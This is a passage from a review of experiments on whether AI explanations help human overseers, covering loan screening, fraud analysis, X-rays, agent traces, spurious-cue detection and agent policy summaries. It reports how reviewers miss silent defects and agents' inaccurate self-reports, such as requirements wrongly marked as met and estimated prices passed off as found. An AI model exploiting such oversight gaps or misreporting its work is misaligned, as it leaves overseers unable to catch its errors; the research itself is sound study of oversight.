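More experiments have compared an explanation with no explanation. A language model's written reasons are the most relevant here, because they are what the loan officer would see. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online and had each make 20 predictions with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half whether a student would pass a course. Some participants saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The model was right about 67% to 76% of the time, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

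The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy, and the type of explanation accounted for only about 1% of the variation in it ($p = 0.44$). The type did affect how often people followed the model ($p = 0.03$), with the clearest increase for the neutral explanations. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

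Marusich and colleagues expected that more persuasive explanations would lead to more reliance and lower accuracy. Instead, reliance levelled off with the extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because participants found the exaggerated language unconvincing. For the bank, this means that an explanation does not need forceful language to make a loan officer less critical of the model's recommendation, and a few plain sentences may be enough.

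*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations, making 3,002 decisions in total. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw AI recommendations, and some saw recommendations with written reasons. Both groups with AI did better than those who worked alone. The written reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the AI's recommendations but did not improve their decisions.

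Lane and colleagues report that screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when rejecting ideas. That figure covers screeners with AI in general, so it does not measure the effect of adding reasons. They also found that people agreed more when the reasons were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria, and suggest that people treat a coherent story as a sign of a good decision. Written reasons also appeared to lead people to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential. An evaluator who rejects a good idea on the AI's advice will probably never find out that it was good.

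### A positive result that did not survive

Two experiments in fraud detection test unusually directly whether laboratory results carry over to real work. In 2021, Jesus and colleagues had three professional fraud analysts review online purchases, and concluded that explanations improved the analysts' accuracy. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, retailer and explanation methods, but under more realistic conditions.

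Amarasinghe and colleagues lowered the share of fraudulent purchases from half in the earlier experiment to 15%, the true rate among purchases sent to analysts. They let participants pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as analysts do in their normal work. They used 500 purchases in each condition, instead of 200 or 300, and added two placebo conditions, in which the "explanation" listed random features or plainly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

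The main measure also changed, from accuracy to the percentage of possible revenue lost. Accuracy treats every error alike, but a retailer loses more from a missed fraud than from a blocked sale. Amarasinghe and colleagues set the loss from a missed fraud at three times the purchase price, and the loss from wrongly blocking a purchase, including the chance of losing the customer, at 0.8 times the price.

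| Analysts saw | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% |
| Data and risk score | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% |
| Score and TreeSHAP explanation | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter explanation | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME explanation | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% |
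| Score and random features | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% |

TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME are feature attribution methods. The risk score alone made analysts faster and more accurate, but they caught no more fraud and lost about as much revenue as before. Adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve any measure of correctness, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by 14 to 16 seconds per purchase. The analysts still felt more confident with the real explanations, and chose the highest confidence rating over ten percentage points more often than with the score alone.

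The analysts caught about 39% of the fraud when they saw real explanations, down from 49%. That would be a serious loss for oversight, but 500 purchases contain only about 75 frauds, so the drop could easily be chance. Tiredness or practice could also have affected the results, because all three analysts saw the data alone first, then the score, and then the explanations, with the placebos last. The experiment removes one of the better reasons for thinking that these explanations help professionals, though it does not prove that they are useless.

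### Explanations that raise suspicion

People may also use an explanation to check whether an AI made a decision for a bad reason, such as someone's gender. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) tested this with an AI that guessed people's occupations from short biographies. The explanations highlighted the words that had influenced the guess. For some participants, these were words relevant to the job, and for others, they were words that revealed gender.

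Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw the gender highlights, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary of the experiment for the University of Texas. Those overrides were no more accurate than overrides by people who saw job-related words highlighted. Neither type of highlight improved accuracy compared with no explanation, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds*.

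Highlighting job-related words caused a different problem. Schoeffer and colleagues found that it led people to rely on the AI in ways that reinforced errors that fit stereotypes, such as mistaking a female professor for a teacher. Participants judged whether the reason looked fair, which told them little about whether this particular guess was correct. Whether a model uses gender or only job-related words, its guess about a given woman can be right or wrong. The loan officer has the same difficulty, because an explanation that mentions religion is a good reason to alert the risk team but does not show whether the applicant can repay the loan.

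*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a slightly better outcome from an experiment on parole decisions, in which explanations built around a fairness criterion had a small positive effect on decisions. The experiment did not establish that the explanations reduced automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice. Participants seemed to move towards the values in the explanations, so the benefit depends on who chooses the criterion. If a bank chose a poor criterion, its officers might follow that too.

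### When an explanation makes an answer cheap to check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that these results are disappointing because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and most explanations don't. A person who doubts the AI's route through a maze can trace it and see whether it hits a wall. A list of feature scores may show a loan officer that income counted for more than age, but the officer can't tell from this whether the recommendation is right.

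Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people overrely on AI because they weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain, and accept the answer when checking seems too much trouble. In their maze experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation saved a lot of effort. Explanations made little difference on easy mazes, which people could check without help.

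The argument can take the form of an inequality. If $c$ is the cost of checking an answer, $p$ the reviewer's estimate of the chance that it is wrong, and $L$ the loss from accepting a wrong answer, a reviewer has reason to check when

$$c < pL$$

An explanation can change both $c$ and $p$. Suppose it cuts the time to check a loan file from ten minutes to one, but sounds so sensible that the officer's estimate of $p$ falls from 5% to 0.5%. Both have fallen tenfold, so the officer has no more reason to check than before. The experiments with written reasons are consistent with this, since plausible sentences make an answer seem more likely to be right without making it easier to verify.

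The type of explanation also affects how well people decide. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants thought aloud as they made predictions with an AI. Feature-based explanations increased overreliance and did not improve decisions. Explanations that showed similar examples led to better decisions than feature-based ones, and helped people and the AI together do better than either alone. This may be because a person can compare an example with the case at hand and notice an important difference.

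The X-ray results support the verification argument only in part. A rib fracture is easy to overlook but fairly easy to confirm once someone points it out. When the advice correctly identified one, 64% of physicians who saw a box made the right diagnosis, compared with 46% of those who saw a typical image. Both groups scored 97% on a collapsed right lung, which most physicians could see for themselves. But the boxes did not clearly help physicians reject false findings. When the advice wrongly reported pneumonia on a normal X-ray, 6 of 28 physicians with boxes made the right diagnosis, compared with 11 of 28 with typical images. These groups are small, but it may be easier to confirm a real fracture in a marked area than to be sure that the area contains no pneumonia.

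In the loan example, the invented income figure is the easiest defect to catch. If the explanation links the figure to the payslip it supposedly came from, the officer can see within seconds that the payslip is missing. The officer can't detect a model's preference that the explanation omits this way, because nothing in the applicant's own file would contradict the stated reason.

### Reviewing the work of AI agents

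AI agents are a hard test of the verification argument, because a single result may depend on dozens of steps. The usual explanation is the trace, a record of those steps, and a reviewer who arrives at the end has to reconstruct what happened from it. Developers who use coding agents mostly review the work after the agent has finished and do little live monitoring, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). They also try to prevent errors by setting limits in advance and planning the task with the agent.

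The trace of a failed run often contains the information needed to catch the error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The median error first appeared 18% of the way through the run, so a reviewer who starts from the final answer may have to go back a long way. People had marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that mark 59% of the time. Wang and colleagues report no human check of Claude's judgements about the unused evidence, so the 72% and 88% are rough estimates of what a reviewer could find in principle.

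*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of what reviewers find. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company and used an agent that browses the web. The agent's trace listed every action with summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once, including working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts at this task, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

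In the second study, the researchers tried three shorter forms of the trace, which they prepared by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A cited summary linked each claim to a screenshot. A specification listed the requirements for the answer, marked whether the agent had met each one, and set out the agent's assumptions. For the aquarium task, one assumption might be that the family lives outside the state and pays the full price.

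Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this, because people can miss a mistake in one step when the overall plan is sensible. The comparison is weak because each design had its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. Participants spent about nine minutes on each wrong answer with the specification, seven with the flowchart and five with the cited summary.

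For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace, so that a reviewer could click on a requirement and go straight to the relevant text and screenshot. Each of the 12 participants judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface, and half of the answers were wrong. The new interface was meant to make checking faster, and on average it did. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. The effect was medium-sized (Hedges' $g = -0.65$, where 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large), although its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

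Overall accuracy rose only from 73% with the ordinary trace to 77% with the new interface ($g = 0.18$). The reported averages imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers in both conditions, 13 of 24. Accuracy rose because they wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. With only 24 wrong answers in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement in catching errors.

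The new interface did make people more confident in the judgements where they missed an error, raising their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale ($g = 0.85$). One likely cause is that the researchers based the specification on the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a green tick next to it. The tick was quick to read, but it only repeated a claim the reviewer was supposed to check. For its loan officers to catch invented income figures, a bank would need to base the tick on the payslip, or on a separate check of it, and not on the model's account.

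A larger experiment examined how people respond when nothing indicates that an agent has failed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python programming tasks each, and a coding agent wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic check and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

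Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, which shows that a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that the work is sound. Dissanayake and colleagues varied how visible the defect was but not which explanation people saw, so the experiment does not show whether a better explanation would have helped.

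Other measures were more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code. They also rated their own checking as more thorough when they caught the defect. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

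A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after adjusting for this. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, some had also described checking less after the system had done well. As agents become more reliable, $p$ falls and reviewers have less reason to check any one result, so they may be less prepared for the errors that remain.

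## Experiments in which people judge a whole classifier

The bank's risk team needs to know how the loan model will treat future applicants, whether that treatment is fair, and whether the model has a defect that nobody has thought to look for. In studies published between 2019 and 2024, researchers gave people versions of all three tasks. The studies used image classifiers, paper recommenders and simple models of tabular data, so the results may not apply to a language model that screens loans.

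### Predicting what a model will do

One way to test whether people understand a model is to ask them to predict its output. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, did this with 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners and 40 images from the internet. Many of the images were hard cases, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey. For each image, participants said whether they would call it a zebra and whether they expected an image classifier to do so.

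Everyone received basic information about the classifier, including its overall accuracy, how often it recognised a zebra, and a few examples of its training images and predictions. One group received nothing more. A second group also saw global explanations, which were scores for how much each of six concepts, such as "striped", "savannah" and "horse shape", contributed to the classifier's zebra predictions in general. The third group saw the global scores and separate scores for each image.

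The method represents a concept as a direction in the classifier's activations. To find the direction for "striped", it trains a simple linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of other images. In one version of the method, the score for a single image is

$$h(\mathbf{a}) - h(\mathbf{a}')$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the image's activation, $\mathbf{a}'$ is the same activation with some of the concept removed, and $h$ is the predicted probability of "zebra". Averaging these scores over many images gives the global score.

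| Explanations | Participants | Accuracy, all 40 images | 19 images the classifier got right | 11 it got wrong | 10 on which people disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Global | 28 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Global and per-image | 23 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Global explanations alone did not improve accuracy and may have slightly reduced it ($p = 0.03$ before correcting for multiple comparisons). Adding the per-image scores raised accuracy substantially. The figures for the three sets of images imply overall accuracies of about 0.66, 0.65 and 0.78. Two of the reported totals therefore look a little high, but the pattern is the same.

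No group saw the per-image scores alone, so the experiment can't show whether the global scores contributed anything to the 0.82. Some participants, though, said they had combined the two kinds of score, giving more weight to a concept in an image if it also mattered globally.

The per-image scores also partly revealed the classifier's prediction. If the classifier gives "zebra" a probability near zero, $h(\mathbf{a})$ is close to zero, and removing a concept can't lower it much further. For the zebra-donkey cross, which the classifier did not label a zebra, every score was zero. A participant who noticed this could often work out the prediction without understanding the classifier. The risk team could not forecast how the loan model will treat next year's applicants this way, because an explanation of a decision exists only after the model has made it. A better test would show people explanations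 for some images and then ask them to predict the output for others.

The experiment also put global explanations at a disadvantage. Schrouff and colleagues point out that it asked about single images, many of them unusual, which is not where a general description should help most. The "no explanation" group had received a short global summary, since *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) counts a model's accuracy and information about its training data as global explanations. The comparison of 0.69 with 0.65 is therefore between a short global summary and a longer one.

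For oversight, the most important images are the 11 the classifier got wrong. On these, the group with both kinds of explanation did only slightly better, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some participants wondered whether the six concepts covered everything the classifier used. A risk team would have the same doubt about any list of factors that somebody else chose.

### Reading too much into an explanation

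People often think they understand something much more deeply than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2021, Chromik and colleagues looked for this illusion in people who read feature attributions for single decisions. According to *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024), the participants drew conclusions about the whole model from these explanations and overestimated how much they had learned. Similarly, a loan officer who has read ten rejections that all cite the debt ratio may feel sure of how the model works, even if it ignores that ratio for self-employed applicants.

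Xuan and colleagues then tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants read explanations of decision trees and logistic regressions that estimated the risk of a disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). These models are simple enough for researchers to check every explanation against them, so any misunderstanding came from the reader.

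Each participant saw two global explanations and two about one person. The global ones were a chart of how important each measurement was to the model, and the full model itself. The other two were a counterfactual and a chart of how the prediction would change with two of the measurements. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained the answer to only one of them.

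When the explanation contained the answer, 85% of participants answered correctly with the chart for one person, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the full model. When the explanation did not contain the answer, the best result was 39%, with counterfactuals, and random guessing would give 33%. Participants should have answered "cannot infer" four times out of eight, but they did so only 1.9 times on average. Those who understood more of what the explanations contained were no better at noticing what was missing.

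The importance chart, for example, showed how much a model relied on BMI. It did not show whether a higher BMI raised or lowered the predicted risk, but many participants thought it did. A risk team could make the same mistake with a chart that ranks "years at current address" near the top, and conclude that the model penalises people who have just moved.

Xuan and colleagues say people over-interpret in both directions, from single cases to the model and from the model to single cases. Their experiment is better evidence for the second, because its statements about per-decision explanations concerned which measurements mattered most for the person the decision was about, not for the model as a whole. The evidence that people generalise from one case to the model therefore comes mainly from Chromik and colleagues.

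Participants who drew an unsupported conclusion were also more confident than those who saw that they could not draw one. This difference was statistically significant for both global explanations but for neither per-decision explanation. People were worse at noticing missing information when the model was a decision tree, perhaps because a tree looks easy to understand. A clear one-page summary of the bank's loan model might therefore need a list of questions it does not answer.

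### Fairness, and using both kinds together

A 2019 experiment by Dodge and colleagues compared per-decision and global explanations for judging the fairness of a model that predicted whether offenders would commit another crime. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, by Radensky, Downey and colleagues, reports that the per-decision explanations were more helpful for spotting unfairness case by case, while people considered the global ones more useful for understanding the model. This supports giving the loan officer reasons for each decision and the risk team a summary of the model. But the results on over-interpretation suggest that people's sense that they understand a model is weak evidence that they could find a defect in it.

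Radensky and colleagues tested whether people do better with global and per-decision explanations together. They used a system that recommends computer science papers by giving a weight to each term. The global explanation listed the 80 terms with the highest weights, and the per-decision explanation listed two to four terms that had led to one recommendation. Thirty researchers spent up to 15 minutes improving their own recommendations. Half used each kind in turn, and the other half had both together.

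Participants who saw both kinds of explanation were more confident that they could explain how the system should change ($p = 0.015$ compared with the global list alone, and $0.030$ compared with per-decision terms alone). Neither difference was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. One participant noticed from the global list that the system was favouring a particular author, a defect nobody had pointed out, and reduced that author's weight.

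In a second experiment, another 30 researchers looked for the system's mistakes. They picked out irrelevant papers among six recommendations, then guessed which of three new papers the system would wrongly rank last. No form of explanation made them more accurate. On one of the two topics, misinformation on social media, people with both kinds of explanation took longer to find the irrelevant papers than people with either kind alone. People with only the global list also made their guess about the wrongly ranked paper faster than people with both kinds. These differences in speed come from 22 people and did not appear on the other topic, and a follow-up did not support them.

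Radensky and colleagues suggest a reason why the global list helped on only one topic. On misinformation, the system had narrowed its search to the coronavirus, so the term "covid" looked out of place in the list. On educational technology for diverse users, the system had focused on ethnic diversity and was missing papers about gender, but nothing in the list looked wrong because terms such as "cultural" belonged there. If they are right, a summary of the loan model could help the risk team notice a broker's name that should not be there, but would be less likely to alert them to a missing check on payslips.

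Results for global explanations have varied across many other experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* suggests that the type of data accounts for some of the variation. In the studies where global explanations improved understanding or reduced misplaced trust, people used tables of data to predict an uncertain outcome, such as reoffending. People can't tell from such a table whether the model's prediction is right, so it helps to know how the model generally works. Where people could check the answer by reading a text, global explanations only added to their workload. Loan applications are mostly tabular, so the bank's risk team should benefit from a summary of the model.

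That explanation is based on only four studies, and they don't fit it well. The survey lists one of the two studies that found no benefit as using tabular data. It also cites a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin as evidence both that global explanations help and that they have no effect.

Expertise may also affect which kind of explanation people use. According to the survey, people who know a field well can judge a case from the raw data, so they rely less on per-decision explanations and more on knowing how the model works overall. Radensky and colleagues cite a study of data scientists in which novices preferred per-decision explanations and experts preferred global ones. These findings are mostly about what people want, and experts might not catch more defects with the explanations they prefer.

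### Looking for a cue that nobody has named

A classifier may learn to recognise arthritis from a tag that one hospital prints on its X-rays. Researchers call the tag a spurious cue, because it predicts arthritis in the training data but has no real connection with the disease. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations reveal such cues to people who do not know what to look for.

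The researchers trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds. To create a defective classifier, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They then added the cue to new images that the classifier had placed in other classes, and measured how often it switched to the class with the cue. They counted a classifier as defective if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

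Adebayo and colleagues tested three types of explanation, two of which explain single decisions. Feature attribution produces a heatmap of the parts of an image that affected the output, and training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The third type, concept activation, is global. It measures how sensitive the prediction of a class is to a concept that the user supplies through example images. Schrouff and colleagues built their method on TCAV, a version of concept activation.

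The heatmaps worked fairly well for the hospital tag but poorly for the blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0.2 to 0.4 means weakly similar. For defective bone-age classifiers, the four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on images with the tag. For the blurred background, they scored only 0.13 to 0.21. An overseer using these heatmaps would probably miss the blur even in images that contain it.

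Heatmaps also raised false alarms. The tag had almost no effect on the decisions of sound bone-age classifiers, but their heatmaps for tagged images still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the ideal for a defective classifier. Among dog-breed classifiers, one attribution method scored higher for the sound ones (0.76) than for the defective ones (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the classifier relies on it. A more reliable check is to add or remove the tag and see whether the output changes, which is how the researchers had sorted the classifiers.

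Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the user supplied them as concepts, but not the blur. When the user supplied only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores for sound and defective classifiers were statistically indistinguishable. Training point ranking required the user to choose a test image containing the cue and then notice the same cue in the training images. So all three types of explanation depended on someone suspecting the cue or finding it by luck.

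Adebayo and colleagues found that concept activation was less prone to false alarms than heatmaps, but Schrouff and colleagues showed that one such method, TCAV, can still produce them. They trained a classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and TCAV rated colour as significant in two of the classifier's three layers, even though colour was irrelevant to the answer. For another classifier's "basketball" category, TCAV gave gender a score of 0.85 and race 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their revised method could not distinguish either score from chance. They warn that this doesn't prove the classifier unbiased. A risk team that used both methods would get conflicting global summaries of the role of race in the same model.

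Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Participants saw | No warning, sound model | No warning, defective model | Warning, sound model | Warning, defective model |
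|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw concept scores rejected the defective model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people without a warning. Among those people, the median rating of the defective model was one point lower than that of the sound model if they saw heatmaps or concept scores, and the same if they saw only predictions. This may be slight evidence that the explanations helped. But a one-point difference may not mean much, since people who had been warned and saw only predictions rated the defective model higher than the sound one, the opposite of what the defect should cause.

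### Differences that a program can detect

An explanation might contain evidence of a defect, even if people can't see that evidence. In the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, sound and defective bone-age classifiers produced quite different heatmaps even for images without the tag, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four attribution methods. The difference might have been a sign of the defect or just ordinary variation, since any two classifiers trained separately will differ somewhat.

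Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, separated these possibilities by training many models to classify simple images of shapes. The cues were a small square, a stripe and random noise across the image. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a program to predict from a single explanation whether the model relied on the cue, using 70 models of each kind for training and the other 30 of each for testing. The program's accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and guessing would give 0.5.

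The score has a basis in information theory. If the program made the best possible use of the explanations, its average error $\ell$, measured in bits, would be

$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart the explanations from affected and unaffected models are. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. In practice the programs were not good enough for this formula to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

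Every type of explanation contained some evidence of the defect. On flat shapes, accuracy was 72% to 83% with heatmaps, 80% to 89% with influential training images, and 71% to 74% with concepts extracted from the model. On three-dimensional scenes, it rose to between 98.7% and 100% with heatmaps but was mostly lower with the other two. Heatmaps from these scenes revealed affected models at least 98% of the time, even when the image lacked the cue and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that a person could have used.

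These results do not contradict the finding that people miss unknown cues, because a program did the judging. The program had also learned from labelled explanations of models with the same cue, an advantage that a risk team would lack. The cue was unknown only in the sense that nobody had described it to the program. To use this method on the loan model, the bank would need dozens of loan models that it knew favoured a certain broker and dozens that it knew did not. A team could build those only if it had already thought of the defect.

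Like a monitor that checks single actions, such a program could raise mostly false alarms if few models had the defect. The team could check each alarm by changing the suspected cue and running the model again, but unlike the automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues, the program does not name the cue.

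## Experiments with summaries of an agent's strategy

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per case, an agent takes a series of actions, and an action that looks harmless may matter because of what it leads to. Policy summaries are meant to convey the overall strategy behind those actions. Researchers have tested them mostly on agents that learned to play video games through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from numerical rewards.

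A state is the agent's situation at one moment, and the agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Many game-playing agents also learn an action value, $Q(s,a)$, which is an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards.

### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses what to show

An overseer could simply watch the agent, but most of what it does is uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, describe an algorithm that looks for the moments when the choice of action matters most. It scores each state by the gap between its best and worst action values:

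$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

In the experiments, the algorithm ran the agent through 50 simulated games and kept the five highest-scoring states. Viewers saw each one in a clip of 40 consecutive states, so that they could see what led to it and what resulted.

Suppose an agent playing Pacman meets the four states below, in order, and the summary has room for two of them. The action values are in expected future points. A power pill briefly lets Pacman eat the ghosts.

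| State | Best action | Second best | Worst | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty junction | 300 | 295 | 290 | 10 | 5 |
| 2. Power pill within reach | 450 | 350 | 330 | 120 | 100 |
| 3. Same junction, ghost on one side | 300 | 295 | 50 | 250 | 5 |
| 4. Ghosts on every side but one | 280 | 60 | 40 | 240 | 220 |

States 1 and 2 fill the summary. State 3 then replaces state 1, which has the lowest score, and state 4 replaces state 2. The viewer sees two escapes from ghosts and never learns whether the agent goes for power pills.

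A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state only with the most similar one already in the summary. State 3 still replaces state 1, because both show the same junction. State 4 most resembles state 3 but has a lower score, so the algorithm discards it and keeps the state with the power pill.

Amir and Amir trained three Pacman agents for different lengths of time, and the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. They then showed people summaries of two agents at a time and asked which one should play on their behalf. Among 40 participants, the odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, and 12 times higher than with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on. In a second experiment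 with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, and 5.2 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

These participants were judging skill, and a skilled agent can still be misaligned. The scores also come from the agent's own action values, so if an agent has not learned that a state is dangerous, the state gets a low score, and the summary may leave out a situation where the agent is likely to fail. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may not recognise the states that people consider important.

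The formula also favours single decisions with large effects. It would probably miss a loan agent that wears down self-employed applicants with repeated requests for documents, because each request changes the expected outcome only slightly. Amir and Amir suggest scoring whole sequences of states, which might catch this kind of behaviour.

### Adding per-decision explanations to the clips

Two experiments varied the choice of clips and the per-decision explanation separately, so their results can show which one helped. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues recruited 133 people and used the Atari version of Pacman. They trained one agent on the normal score, one on rewards for power pills only, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost.

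The Atari game has nine actions, some of them redundant. An agent may rarely try some actions, so its lowest action value can be arbitrary. Huber and colleagues therefore subtracted the second-highest value from the highest. In the four-state example, this measure ranks states 4 and 2 highest. State 3 falls to a score of 5 because the agent has other safe exits.

Half the participants saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and half saw random moments of play. Some in each half also saw saliency maps, which are feature attribution heatmaps of the screen. Participants named the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right choices and losing points for wrong ones. They also picked the agent that played better from each of three pairs.

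| Clips | Saliency maps | Score for naming objects | Better player chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of clips made most of the difference. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved the naming of objects with or without maps, and the choice of player when there were no maps. Adding maps did not significantly improve either. Maps may have done harm when people saw random clips, where the score for naming objects fell by half. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement, but their p-value of 0.965 implies that a test for a decline would have given about 0.035, before any correction for the number of tests.

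One reason may be that the maps were hard to interpret. Some people in pilot studies took widely spread attention as a sign of a good agent, when in fact the agent had not yet learned what was important. The researchers also found that the maps hardly depended on which action they were supposed to explain.

When people described the agents' strategies in their own words, those who saw both HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and maps scored 2.13, compared with 1.50 for those who saw only the clips ($p = 0.088$). They scored higher mainly because they noticed that the agents relied on the area right around Pacman. The clips were more useful for identifying the agents' goals, such as eating power pills.

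No group saw only per-decision explanations. Huber and colleagues point out that such a group is impossible, because each explanation is about a particular state and someone has to choose which states to show. Someone also had to choose the cases in the X-ray and loan experiments. Whoever chooses the cases a reviewer sees partly determines what the reviewer will believe about the whole system.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the saliency maps with a more direct explanation. Reward decomposition trains an agent to estimate each type of future reward separately. The action value is then the sum over the reward types $c$:

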